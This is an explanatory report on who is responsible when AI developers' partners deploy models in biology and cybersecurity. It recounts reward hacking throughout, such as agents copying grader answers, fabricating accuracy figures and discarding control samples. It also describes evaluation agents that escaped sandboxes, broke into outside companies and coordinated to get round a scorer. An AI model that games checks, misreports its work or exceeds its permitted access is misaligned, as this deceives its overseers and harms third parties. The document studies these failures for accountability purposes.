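# What AI developers owe when corporate partners' high-risk deployments fail

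## Developers, partners and the kinds of failure at issue

AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train AI models and decide how to release them. Other organisations often put these models to use. A bank may run one in its customer service, a drug company may plan experiments with one, and a security firm may have one attack a practice network. A partner is an organisation that uses or tests a developer's model in its own work under an agreement with the developer. The people a failure hurts may belong to neither. An AI agent is a model set up to pursue a task over many steps, using tools such as code or databases. If an agent breaks into the servers of an outside company, that company is a third party, and it usually has no agreement with the developer or the partner.

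Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, describe what each party in this chain knows. The developer knows the model's limits and how it tends to fail, but not what others will do with it. The firm that adapts the model for a particular job is often smaller and less technically able, yet it adapts the model for the settings where harm occurs. Whoever deploys the product understands the use best, but may never hear of weaknesses that companies earlier in the chain have found, most likely because those companies keep them confidential. No party knows all of this, and Reed and colleagues conclude that a regulator who placed every duty on one party would hold it responsible for things it could neither know nor control.

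*Effective Accountability Along the AI Value Chain*, a paper from the software trade association BSA, argues that each company's responsibilities should fit its role, since a developer generally can't see how a customer deploys its tools. This is sensible but incomplete, because if each company answers only for its own part, no one answers for harm that arises from how the parts interact.

### Four kinds of partner

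The most familiar kind of partner builds a product on a general-purpose AI model, the EU AI Act's term for a model that can do many tasks and go into many products. The partner writes the instructions, connects its own data, and may fine-tune the model by training it further on its own examples. The workflow consists of all this plus the tools, permissions, automatic checks and any human review.

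*Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) points out that many eventual uses of a general model are hard or impossible to foresee, and that the law is usually reluctant to blame the maker of a general tool with many lawful uses. Nobody sues the inventor of the telephone, for example, over a crime arranged by phone. But the paper doesn't excuse developers, because they keep access to the core of the system, can still control what they have released, and have great power over their customers, who have few other suppliers to choose from. A developer can't see the rest of the product, but if the model runs on the developer's own servers, it can change the model, filter inputs and outputs, or close the customer's account.

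Under gated access, some partners get a model that the public cannot use. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes a version of GPT-5.5 with extra training in the life sciences, open only to organisations that OpenAI has approved. OpenAI trained it not to refuse sophisticated biology questions, though it should still refuse malicious requests that would help someone make a biological weapon. The main safeguard is therefore customer vetting. After granting access, OpenAI monitors use and can ask for information, insist on security repairs, or narrow or end the access. However, the model lacks the automatic monitors that block potentially unsafe answers in real time on OpenAI's mass-market flagship models, so OpenAI may find out about an unsafe answer only after the partner has received it.

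Contractors that test models work more closely with the developer, and the models they handle may not have been released. Irregular, a security company, supplies Anthropic with simulated targets for capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a practice system and retrieve hidden data. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that models reached the internet in six of 141,006 test runs and gained access to the real systems of three organisations. In this arrangement, the developer decides nearly everything, including which model to test, what the prompt tells it, and whether the usual protections are on. It can also stop testing at once, and Anthropic halted all its cyber evaluations on the day it found the first suspicious transcripts. But Anthropic had failed to check the test environment, and neither company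 had noticed that the test machines had a live internet connection.

Users of openly released weights are at the other extreme. Weights are a model's trained parameters, and anyone may use, inspect and fine-tune those of an open-weight model, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya. Such a user is a partner only in a loose sense, since their only agreement with the developer may be a licence that comes with the download. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued in July 2026 that guardrails and monitoring are very difficult to apply to these models and that nobody can withdraw the weights once they are released. Anthropic sells closed models and so has an interest in this argument, but the point about withdrawal is correct. The developer's important decisions therefore come before release, when it chooses what to train the model on, how hard to test it and whether to publish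 it.

### Four kinds of failure

In deliberate misuse, someone intentionally uses the model to cause harm. For example, a technician at an approved biology company might ask it for help weaponising a pathogen.

A model error is a fault that the model shows in almost any reasonable setting. Fabrication is the standard case. Wang and colleagues note that general-purpose systems regularly produce invented names, quotations and sources, and that people have already sued over alleged libels.

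Faulty set-up is the partner's own mistake. Suppose a hospital means to connect an agent to a copy of its appointment records but connects it to the live ones instead. The agent deletes the old entries, as instructed, and 200 patients lose their appointments. A different model, or even a simple script, would have done the same damage.

Workflow-level failure is harder to attribute to anyone, because the harm arises only when the model and workflow interact. Neumann and Singh (2026), in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, give a hypothetical example. An employee types "I'm feeling overwhelmed" into a company's mental-health chatbot. The system fetches the employee's recent messages, which are about deadlines and late nights, and an outside AI service reads everything and classifies it as a crisis. A crisis plan goes to the company's server, a language model writes a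 matching therapeutic reply, and a moment of stress becomes a high-priority case with a formal report, even though no component malfunctioned. A more cautious classifier would have prevented the report, but so would a workflow that didn't fetch private messages or one that required a person to review the case before anything was filed.

Reward hacking can also cause this kind of failure: an agent satisfies the scorer (the workflow's automatic check of success) without doing what the scorer is meant to measure.

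One way to tell these cases apart is to change one thing at a time. If the hospital switched models, the appointments would still vanish. A model that fabricates quotations will also do so in another office, though a good fact-checker may catch them. Changing either the model or the partner's system would prevent the chatbot's failure. The test is rough because a partner often cannot separate the parts of its system so neatly. Neumann and Singh borrow a comparison with blended soup, in which the combination itself may taste wrong, unlike a salad, from which you can pick out the bad ingredient.

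Anthropic's incidents show how the categories overlap. The company had incorrectly told its models that they had no internet access, and it judged the events to be closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models' training. That seems right for the start of each incident. Yet the models behaved differently once there were signs that the targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised a real system and kept attacking it, while a newer research model stopped. Anthropic cautions that these were different scenarios and were not designed as a comparison. But if the choice of model can affect how far the damage goes, the faulty connection was only part of the failure.

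### Responsibility, accountability and liability

A developer can be "responsible" for such an event in several senses. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes them, building on the work of the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart.

Causal responsibility means only that someone was a cause of what happened, not necessarily the main one. Porter and colleagues use a test from legal theory called NESS, short for "necessary element of a sufficient set". Under this test, something is a cause if it belongs to a group of conditions that together were enough to bring about the outcome, and the group would not have been enough without it. In the chatbot example, the supplier of the crisis classifier, the employer who fed it private messages and the employee who typed the sentence that started the sequence of events all pass this test. The developer of the language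 model has a weaker connection to the report, because the system had already classified the case as a crisis before that model produced any text.

A party can easily be a cause of a failure, then, but it is morally responsible only if it could have chosen otherwise and was in a position to foresee the consequences. Porter and colleagues add that a party deserves blame only if it also fell short of a moral duty or of the care that people can generally expect of one another. Some of those duties come with a role. For example, an engineer who designs a test environment has duties that the company's accountant does not.

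Legal responsibility means that a court can impose a punishment or order compensation. Negligence is the most common ground for compensation claims in English-speaking countries. The injured party has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused the harm, and that the duty covered that kind of harm. Contracts are of little use to third parties because, with few exceptions, those who sign them owe duties only to each other. The AI system itself bears neither moral nor legal responsibility. Porter and colleagues hold that it can't choose to act otherwise, and no legal system treats it as a person.

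In 2018 an Uber test car in self-driving mode killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona. The safety driver had been negligent, and investigators also documented serious engineering failures at Uber, but only the driver carried criminal liability. Porter and colleagues call someone in that position, last in a long chain and easiest to pursue, a "liability sink". A small partner at the end of a developer's supply chain could end up in much the same position.

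Accountability also differs from liability. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes accountable parties, who answer for a harm, from liable parties, who compensate the victims. It draws on the political scientist Mark Bovens, who considers an actor accountable when it has an enforceable obligation to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, such as a regulator or the people it has harmed, that can question it and pass judgement. In practice, people expect repair as well as explanation. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, includes remediation in its 2026 guidance for companies that make or use AI, but keeps these voluntary expectations separate from legal liability.

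A company can accept responsibility for explaining and repairing a failure without agreeing to pay damages. After its test incidents, Anthropic published an account, contacted the organisations whose systems its models had entered, and wrote that it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". This commitment did not include paying damages. Conversely, under strict liability a company may have to pay damages even if nobody has shown that it did anything wrong.

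The public seems to make a similar distinction. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study of mock jurors, notes that people assign moral blame and financial responsibility differently. It cites earlier survey work in which respondents held both developers and users responsible for harms that machines caused but expected developers to pay more.

### Why biology and cybersecurity are hard cases

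Both fields are dual-use, meaning the same skill can be used for defence and attack. A model that can find the weak point in a company's network helps both the engineer who wants to close it and the thief who wants to get in. A model that can work out why a laboratory procedure failed is useful to a vaccine researcher, and some of the same knowledge would help someone growing a dangerous virus. GPT-Rosalind-5.5 scored 63.2% on OpenAI's test of practical laboratory work, against 55.8% for the ordinary GPT-5.5, and no developer can sell that improvement without also selling the part that could be misused.

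People disagree about whether capable models help attackers or defenders more. Amodei worries that such a model might let an attacker quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon, while the defence would take years even if all went well. He was replying to an open letter from technology companies which argued that broad access helps defenders, and he concedes that testing should settle the matter. Mishcon de Reya finds Anthropic's concerns about cybersecurity credible, but adds that restrictions may favour large AI companies and won't keep sophisticated attackers from getting the capability elsewhere. In biology, the size of the danger is also uncertain because, as Wang and colleagues observe, a model may lower the knowledge barrier, but a weapon still takes real-world capabilities.

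The harm in these fields also tends to fall on outsiders. In one of Anthropic's incidents, a model published a malicious software package on a public registry, where it stayed for about an hour. Fifteen real systems downloaded and ran it. One belonged to a security company that had no part in the exercise, and the model used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure. An infection that escaped from a laboratory would be even less likely to affect only the parties to a contract.

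The developer's position is awkward because legitimate partners in these fields often need it to relax the normal safeguards, meaning the refusals, filters and monitoring with which a developer usually releases a model. A biologist can't do much with a model that refuses every question about pathogens, and a tester can't measure what a model is capable of if it refuses to try. Anthropic says that running cyber evaluations without the release safeguards is standard practice. It also says that the safeguards on its public models, which were switched off in the three incidents, would have blocked what happened to the outsiders.

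So the partner needs the less restricted model, the developer agrees to supply it, and third parties bear part of the risk. When such a deployment injures a third party, and the failure arose in the partner's workflow rather than in the model alone, what does the developer have to explain, repair or pay for? What should it have done beforehand?

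## Reward hacking in a partner's workflow

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) uses the standard definition of reward hacking, which is optimising an imperfect proxy for a goal in a way that raises measured performance without a matching gain in the goal itself. Let S be the score an action earns and V its value to whoever set the task. An agent that takes action a instead of an honest attempt h has hacked its reward if S(a) is greater than S(h) but V(a) is no greater than V(h).

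Companies rely on stand-ins because the real goal is usually slow or expensive to measure. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), an overview from the research institute MIRI, gives the examples of user ratings as a stand-in for helpful conversation and automated tests as a stand-in for working code. Sometimes the value lies in how the agent gets its answer. For example, the organiser of a capture-the-flag exercise already has the flag and wants to know whether the model can break in, so a flag copied from a website is useless.

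The term "reward" comes from training and applies only loosely to a partner's workflow. Once the model is in use, nobody normally adjusts it after each task. The partner's scorer accepts the work, rejects it or sends the agent back to try again. But the developer trained the model on scored tasks, and the model may carry habits from that training into the partner's workflow.

### The tendency and the opening

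In reinforcement learning, the developer gives a model many tasks, an automatic grader scores each attempt, and training makes higher-scoring behaviour more likely. If cheating gets full marks, training makes cheating more likely. OpenAI found an example in its own training records. An agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original, but it gained access to the original and copied it exactly. The grader rewarded the copy, and training reinforced the behaviour. OpenAI tries to catch such cases and says it has patched the vast majority of those it has seen.

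The partner then gives the trained model a job, some tools, instructions and a scorer. This setup leaves an opening for reward hacking if the agent can raise the score without doing the work. For example, the tests may sit in a folder that the agent can edit, or the scorer may check only that a report has the right headings. Instructions can also create an opening, especially if they demand a result that an honest attempt can't deliver.

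Reward hacking requires both a tendency to cheat and an opportunity. *Signed RL Environments* (2026) cites evidence for both: leading agents take shortcuts when they can, and rewarding shortcuts in training teaches agents to take them. Even a strong tendency to cheat has little effect if the model can't reach or fool the scorer, and a model without the tendency may leave an answer file alone even if the file is in plain view.

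Models differ in their tendency to hack rewards. In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, researchers fine-tuned two families of open-weight models and found that OpenAI's GPT-OSS models carried hacking over to new coding problems much more readily than the Qwen 3 models did. The software around the model also matters. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* describes a system that repeatedly rewrote this software to get better grades on research tasks. On a separate set of programming tasks, the rate of reward hacking fell from 55% for the starting agent to 32% for a late version, though the experiment doesn't show which rewrites were responsible.

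A partner that fine-tunes a model can add to its tendency to reward hack, as well as giving it the opportunity. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) trained an open-weight OpenAI model on coding tasks with exploitable tests. Some versions had first gone through "character training", which tries to give a model good values, but this did not prevent reward hacking. A company that fine-tuned a model against its own exploitable tests could get the same result by accident.

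### Error, fabrication and misuse

An agent that misreads a column and reports the wrong compound has made an honest error. The error may raise or lower the score, and the agent will probably still make it under a different scorer. Reward hacking exploits a flaw in the scorer to get a higher score, so if the partner fixes the flaw, that particular behaviour should no longer raise the score.

A model's awareness that it is cheating is a less reliable sign of reward hacking. *BAITBENCH* (2026), a test with shortcuts planted in machine-learning tasks, found that agents frequently submitted exploits they had recognised as invalid. But models in British government tests often described their cheating as allowed, possibly because they had misunderstood the rules. When measuring cheating, NIST, the US standards institute, disregards what the model understood and considers only whether the solution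 defeated the evaluator's intent. That seems right for a partner too, since a false result does the same harm whether or not the model knew it was cheating. Awareness matters more in deciding what the developer should have trained the model not to do.

Fabrication overlaps with reward hacking. NDTV reported on a study in which two AI research tools, Agent Laboratory and AI Scientist v2, made up results when experiments didn't go as expected. An agent that invents a result because its score depends on reporting one is doing both, while a chatbot that invents a quotation in casual, unscored conversation is only fabricating.

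Misuse differs from reward hacking because the agent is following orders, as when a scientist tells it to hide unfavourable data. In the next example, nobody gives such an order.

### A drug screen that triples its score

Suppose a drug company has an agent screen 10,000 compounds, of which 100 are active against a disease. The workflow finds 90 of the active compounds and wrongly flags 1% of the 9,900 inactive ones, which adds 99 false hits. Of the 189 hits, 48% are real, which is a respectable result for a first screen.

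The false hits come from chance variation in the readings. The laboratory measures this variation with control samples that contain no active compound. The workflow flags a compound if its reading is more than 2.33 standard deviations above the average control. If the readings follow a normal distribution, 1% of inactive compounds will be flagged by chance.

Now the company starts to score the agent on the number of hits that pass a quality check, which tests whether the controls agree with one another. The agent discards controls with unusually high or low readings. The remaining controls agree, so the check passes, but they also make the chance variation look smaller than it is. If the measured standard deviation drops to 71% of its true value, the threshold for a hit falls to about 1.65 true standard deviations, and 5% of inactive compounds exceed it.

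| | All controls kept | Awkward controls discarded |
|---|---|---|
| Active compounds flagged | 90 | 90 |
| Inactive compounds flagged | 99 | 495 |
| Reported hits (the agent's score) | 189 | 585 |
| Share of hits that are real | 48% | 15% |

The score has tripled, but the science has got worse. If each follow-up experiment costs $1,000, the company now spends $585,000 instead of $189,000 to find the same 90 compounds. A lower bar might find some of the ten actives the first screen missed, but even if it found all ten, only 17% of the hits would be real.

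A reader of the final report might see nothing wrong, because careful analysts discard outliers too. The company could still detect the problem fairly cheaply by retesting 50 random hits. On average, it would confirm about 24 if the original analysis had kept all the controls and about 8 if it had not. This is a workflow-level failure because the company could have prevented it by keeping the controls out of the agent's reach, and a model that left awkward controls alone would also have prevented it.

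Here the company mostly hurts itself. The risk to third parties would be greater in a safety screen where the agent was scored on how many compounds it cleared as harmless. The extra errors would then be toxic compounds cleared as harmless, and some might reach volunteers in a trial.

A training experiment in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) had a similar outcome. A model wrote biographies, and its reward combined three measures, including detail and correctness. Without a monitor, its detail score rose from 0.30 to 0.96 while correctness fell from 0.23 to 0.11. The model had learned to pad the biographies with exact dates, institutions and awards, many of them false, and the overall score still looked good.

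### How often agents do it

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek on realistic computer work: building data pipelines, searching logs, speeding up programs and reconstructing damaged records. Every task had an honest solution, but the environment also offered shortcuts. The agents could run commands and edit files, and their instructions didn't mention cheating or oversight. A grader the agents could not access recalculated the results, and a separate set of rules checked the logs for exploits, so a run could count as both correct and dishonest.

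In one task, the agent had to search a large log for certain records, which takes about eight steps. OpenAI's o3 found the grader's file of precomputed answers and copied them in two steps. In another task, the agent had to train a model and report its accuracy. DeepSeek-R1-Zero read the script that checked submissions, saw that the script never opened the trained model, and submitted an empty file with invented accuracy figures. In its written reasoning, it described this as prioritising a valid submission under time pressure.

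Exploit rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The most informative comparison is between R1-Zero and DeepSeek-V3, which share an architecture and initial training. R1-Zero then learned through reinforcement learning, while V3 learned its later behaviour mainly from examples and exploited 0.6% of the time. Thaman treats this difference as strong evidence about the training method but not as proof, because the two models differ in everything after the initial training.

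Thaman then hardened the environment without changing the models. The new version randomised intermediate results, verified each step, rejected malformed output by default, protected the files that affected the score, and removed access to files the agents didn't need. The average exploit rate fell by about 88%, from 6.5% to 0.8%. The success rate barely changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%, which suggests the agents could do most of the work without cheating. The original environment was probably not unusually weak, because Thaman modelled it on common practice, in which agents can often read the test files.

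Some of the cheating returned when honest work took more steps or had to fit a tighter budget. The two Claude models that had scored zero cheated 1.8% and 1.2% of the time, and R1-Zero reached 22.3%. The increases for the two Claude models are too small to be significant on their own, but no model's rate fell. Rates also jumped in chains of five steps, because the fifth step was the first whose result the agent couldn't check. A partner that tests an agent on short, easy jobs may therefore learn little about how it will behave on long ones. The specific rates are dated, since several newer generations of models have come out.

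Hamin and Edelman, of NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the US, found lower rates when they searched the centre's own test logs in 2025. They distinguish solution contamination, where a model finds the answer somewhere, from grader gaming, where it exploits a flaw in the scoring. On Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag challenges, models succeeded by looking up flags or walkthroughs online in at least 0.3% of logs. On an internal cybersecurity test, they succeeded by crashing the target server instead of exploiting the intended weakness in at least 4.8% of logs. On a coding benchmark, models looked up newer versions of the code in at least 0.1% of logs and switched off checks in at least 0.2%.

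*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers more recent models and reports that every model tested tried to cheat some of the time on cybersecurity tasks. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives a rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4. More capable models did not consistently cheat more or less often, and AISI infers that the details of training matter a great deal. AISI also asked the models about cheating they had attempted, and in less than half of cases the models described it as wrong.

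*BAITBENCH* found reward hacking in 57.1% of runs across seven leading agents. Adding a prompt that stressed valid results lowered the rate by only 6.2 percentage points. Its designers planted the shortcuts, so the 57.1% rate is weak evidence of how often agents would do this in an ordinary office. Rates this far apart can't measure a fixed property of AI agents, because they depend heavily on what the environment allows and what counts as a violation.

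Reports from users are even harder to interpret. According to *3,607 Reasons to Review Your Codex CLI Configuration* (Vaughan, 2026), the website rewardhacking.org has collected 3,607 reports of misbehaving agents from public posts between January 2025 and June 2026. An AI classifier labelled only 217 of them (6%) as reward hacking. The largest category, at 43.4%, was overeagerness, where an agent does its task and then does other things that nobody authorised. About a fifth of the incidents caused significant or severe harm.

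Nobody has verified every report, and people are more likely to post about a dramatic failure than a dull one. Successful reward hacking may even be underrepresented, since the victim thinks the work went well. It is also unknown how many sessions the reports come from. If the 217 cases came from 100,000 sessions, the rate would be about 1 in 460, but if they came from 10 million, it would be about 1 in 46,000. Vaughan finds the patterns too consistent to dismiss, though a consistent bias would also produce consistent patterns. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a list curated by the AI testing organisation METR, has only 44 entries, all of which involve agents acting clearly against a user's intention. These collections show what can go wrong, but a partner can't use them to estimate how likely it is.

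### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure whether a model can turn a software weakness into a working attack. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards, as is usual in such tests. Agents escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

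The agents ran code on 41 of the production workers that serve Hugging Face's datasets, obtained internal credentials, saw a limited amount of internal data and downloaded four private code repositories. They also broke into part of another outside service. The main intrusion lasted from July 11 to July 13, but OpenAI didn't detect suspicious activity until July 19, and it informed Hugging Face the next day. OpenAI says its own customers' data was unaffected.

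According to OpenAI's report, the agents behaved this way partly because training had rewarded some forms of cheating, and cheating had become more common over the training runs behind the incident. The models also rarely gave up, and the longer they worked on a task, the more likely they were to try something out of bounds.

The test itself made this worse because 198 of its 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and at least some of these were unintentionally impossible. The unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on a message board they had improvised.

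People also missed warnings. On June 27 a monitoring tool alerted staff to unusual activity from an ExploitGym run, but they decided they didn't need to stop it. In early July they discovered that agents had compromised an internal service. They took the service offline and made repairs, but cybersecurity tests resumed on July 7.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), from METR and the AI safety group Redwood Research, conclude in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked, whereas OpenAI describes them as looking for solutions online. On the investigators' account, the agents believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained each flag, and hundreds of them attacked an outside company partly to get around that check. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI had never built it.

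About 1,200 agents used the message board, and about 700 joined the attack. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents recognised the activity as out of scope and unethical, which rules out honest error. The investigators took no payment, but OpenAI could redact non-public information. The investigators also had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

After the incident, OpenAI ran similar tests with the instructions and surrounding software of Codex, its coding product. In preliminary experiments, the models' tendency to compromise outside infrastructure could drop to less than 1% of the earlier level. OpenAI has an interest in showing that its products are safer than its laboratory, but the result fits Thaman's finding that the workflow can suppress a tendency the model still has.

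OpenAI had no partner to share the blame in this case. It trained the models, chose the test, ran the environment and handled the alerts. If a security firm had instead run the same tasks on its own machines under gated access, the tendency to cheat would still have come from OpenAI, but the impossible tasks and the weak containment would have been the firm's doing. Hugging Face would have suffered the same damage.

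### Biology and scientific data

There seems to be no public, well-documented case in which an agent gamed the scorer in a biology company's workflow and hurt someone outside the company. The closest examples come from a contest, medical imaging and data analysis.

Arc Institute's *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up* describes a contest to predict how human stem cells react when researchers turn down particular genes. On one of the three measures, the average error across all genes, nearly every entry did worse than a simple baseline. The rules didn't penalise this, so the leading teams concentrated on the other two. Teams could raise their score on one of those by predicting larger effects, though they still needed real biological signal to win. Arc Institute's *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* (2026) concludes that narrow scoring "invites optimization against the metric rather than the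 biology", and the 2026 contest uses six measures. The competitors were human teams working within the rules, so the scoring flaw was enough to produce this behaviour without any tendency learned by an AI agent.

Rogero mentions an older medical example. Researchers trained models to find pneumonia in chest scans, and the models learned to recognise scans from hospitals where pneumonia was common. They did much worse on unfamiliar scans. Rogero counts this as reward hacking and notes that it happened without reinforcement learning. It fits the broad definition, although no agent was choosing whether to do the task honestly or cheat.

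Data analysis provides better evidence. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, gave four leading agents simulated data with no real effects and asked for "one compelling, defensible finding". The agents reported a statistically significant result in 54% (Claude Opus 5.5) to 98% of cases, and GPT-6.1-Sol did so in 88%. A single valid test, fixed in advance, would do so 5% of the time. An analyst would have to run about 15 independent tests and report the best one to reach 54% by luck, and about 41 to reach 88%.

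The wording of the request matters because a "compelling" finding is in practice one with a low p-value, the usual measure of statistical significance. A researcher who uses that word has told the agent how to score its results, perhaps without noticing. The choice of model matters too. When Gunsilius and colleagues gave agents data from a well-known economics paper and asked for the most compelling result, GPT-6.1-Sol was nearly twice as likely to report its chosen analysis when the numbers looked favourable, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 consistently used the same analysis.

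In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave agents opposing beliefs about four scientific questions, including whether the balance of two groups of gut bacteria affects body mass. Each agent tried 100 analyses and chose one to report. Agents with opposing beliefs reached different conclusions from the same data, yet 86% of the reports passed an AI review for major errors. In a sample of 40 reports, 78% were passed by a majority of human experts. This is selective reporting rather than reward hacking in the strict sense, because no scorer rewarded a particular answer. But it shows that reviewing only the finished report would protect the drug company poorly.

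Access to an agent's logs and code helps detect reward hacking. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) tested whether an AI classifier could detect when research systems had tried several methods and reported only the best. The classifier caught 32% of these cases from the finished paper alone and 67% when it also had the logs and code. It wrongly flagged about a quarter of clean cases either way.

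Conclusions are also harder to check in biology than in programming. A coding agent can run its program to see whether it works. *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* (2026) points out that an agent analysing biological data has no direct access to experiments, so it can't check its conclusion against the organism. In the drug screen, nobody knows whether the hits are real until someone retests them. The shortage of documented cases may therefore mean that they are rare, or that nobody has noticed them.

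### Is the developer always at fault?

There is a reasonable case for blaming the developer. The partner didn't train the model and can't inspect how the developer trained it. If a human analyst threw out control samples to meet a target, most people would blame the analyst, even if they thought the target was foolish. An agent can't bear blame, so the blame might pass to the company that shaped its behaviour. AISI's results strengthen this argument, because if training affects how often a model cheats, the developer can act to reduce the cheating.

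However, the experiments don't support blaming the developer every time. In Thaman's tests, the exploit rate was about 96% lower for DeepSeek-V3 than for R1-Zero, and hardening the environment cut the average rate by about 88%. These figures add up to far more than 100% because either change can prevent many of the same failures, so they can't be used to divide fault between the developer and the partner. Under the NESS test of causation, the model's tendency to exploit and the opening the partner left are both causes, and fault depends on what each party should have done.

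A partner may also have created most of the problem, by fine-tuning the model on exploitable tasks or by demanding a result that the data can't support. Even a partner that does neither can test its scorer before relying on it. *Signed RL Environments*, for example, provides each task with two honest solutions that must pass and a set of scripted cheats that must fail. A partner that has never tried to cheat its own scorer has weak grounds for complaint when an agent cheats it.

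But developers can't expect partners to remove every opportunity for reward hacking. Even AISI, which employs specialists in this field, misconfigured one of its tests and made the task impossible. The model ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's own systems. Secure infrastructure prevented any damage, but an ordinary company may not have that protection. Developers now have ample reason to foresee that partners will make such mistakes and that some models will exploit them.

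So the claim is false as a general rule, although the developer will often share the fault. In the drug screen, the company would bear most of the fault if it had left the controls editable after the developer warned that the agent might tamper with its inputs. The developer would bear most of it if it had seen agents discard controls in its own tests and said nothing.

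## Shared causes: security tests that reached real companies

OpenAI both trained the models and ran the test when its agents broke into Hugging Face. Developers often divide this work with a contractor. Irregular, the security company that builds practice targets for Anthropic, also works for OpenAI and Meta, according to ComplexDiscovery. In 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google broke into real organisations' systems during Irregular's exercises. The public accounts give enough detail to examine what the developers and Irregular each contributed to these break-ins.

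### Anthropic's models at Irregular

OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face attack on July 21 prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic started on July 23 and had found three incidents by the next day, the earliest from April. On July 27 it notified Irregular and the three organisations whose systems its models had entered. At first it reached two of those organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

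In all three incidents, the prompt wrongly described the model as having no internet access and set no limits on where it could look for the flag. Anthropic had switched off its usual safeguards, but the models had been through their normal safety training.

Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that happened to have the same name as its fictional target. In four runs, the model made no progress against the simulated target, found the real company's website and broke in using basic techniques. It obtained credentials and access to several hundred rows of real data, and in one run it deleted a user's account. The model wrote in its reasoning that the site was real, but treated it as part of the exercise because the name matched and the exercise network could reach it.

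Claude Mythos 5 published the malicious software package described earlier. Registering an account to publish it took great effort, including failed attempts to find money for a phone number. Early on, the model wrote that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but it then concluded again that everything was simulated. One of its arguments was that the systems gave the year as 2026. Anthropic now believes that all 15 systems that installed the package belonged to security vendors that install new packages to inspect them.

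An unreleased research model's target machine shut down automatically after 24 hours. The model then scanned about 9,000 other machines and broke into one company's application. It later recognised that the company was real and had nothing to do with the exercise, and it stopped.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 9, 2026) adds a fourth incident, from January. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to abandon the task, but a fault in Anthropic's test software stopped the command for doing so from working. The model tried to give up seven more times. It also broke into an outside party's machine and read one person's personal information. Anthropic's July search had missed this run, and staff found it in August while gathering records for an outside review by METR. A much wider search of 481 million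 transcripts found nothing else as serious.

The September assessment also changes the comparison between the models. Anthropic's researchers reran each model from chosen points in the original record, sometimes after editing what the model had just seen. When they restarted the research model at the moment it recognised a real company, it backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. In July, Anthropic had presented this model's decision to stop as a hopeful sign about newer models, but it now says the decision may have been luck.

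### One environment, four developers

Irregular notified OpenAI of a similar incident on July 29. According to OpenAI (2026), its models had also been told they had no internet access, and the fictional target's name matched a real domain. A model broke into the real website, then found and used credentials for operating it. On August 6, Maundrill (2026) reported in *Meta Joins OpenAI and Anthropic in Reporting AI Exploit Incident* that a Meta model had exploited an outside organisation's security flaw during an evaluation.

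Google's case was the last of the four to become public. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reported on September 19 that Google had confirmed its Gemini model broke into three company systems in May. Irregular then said that all four developers' cases were part of one issue and that it had told the relevant developers in late July.

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* gives the contractor's account. The exercise whose fictional company name matched a real domain tested whether a model could help a malicious employee get into a company's production database. Irregular usually checks that its fictional names don't belong to anyone, but the real domain was obscure and the check missed it. The instructions gave the internal addresses where the model should find its target, and in the vast majority of runs the model stayed within them. Irregular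 also says that the work is usually done in 48 to 72 hours, and that the intrusions were hard to spot because they came late in long runs whose logs were already full of simulated attacks.

The instructions and Anthropic's description of its prompt are compatible, because a prompt can include the target's location without instructing the model to leave everything else alone.

Irregular's claim that the issue "originated from a single evaluation scenario" is harder to accept. The matching name is consistent with that claim, but Anthropic describes a different fictional scenario for each incident, and only Opus 4.7 attacked the company with that name. The common factor is the open internet connection, and Irregular itself attributes most of the problems to its internet controls.

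Irregular also stresses that intrusions occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations. But the company runs at least thousands of simulations before a model's release, and even a low rate can make an intrusion likely over that many runs. If the rate were 1 in 10,000 and a contractor ran 5,000 independent simulations for each of four releases, the chance of at least one intrusion would be about 86%.

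The company with the matching name may have had several intruders. Irregular says different models targeted the domain, and Anthropic reports that Opus 4.7 found user accounts there that other AI agents had probably created. A company in that position may not be able to tell which developer's model took what.

### The AI Security Institute's test

AISI's *Incident Report* says AISI deliberately gave agents internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. AISI had also switched off the developers' cybersecurity filters, which it is allowed to do as a trusted tester.

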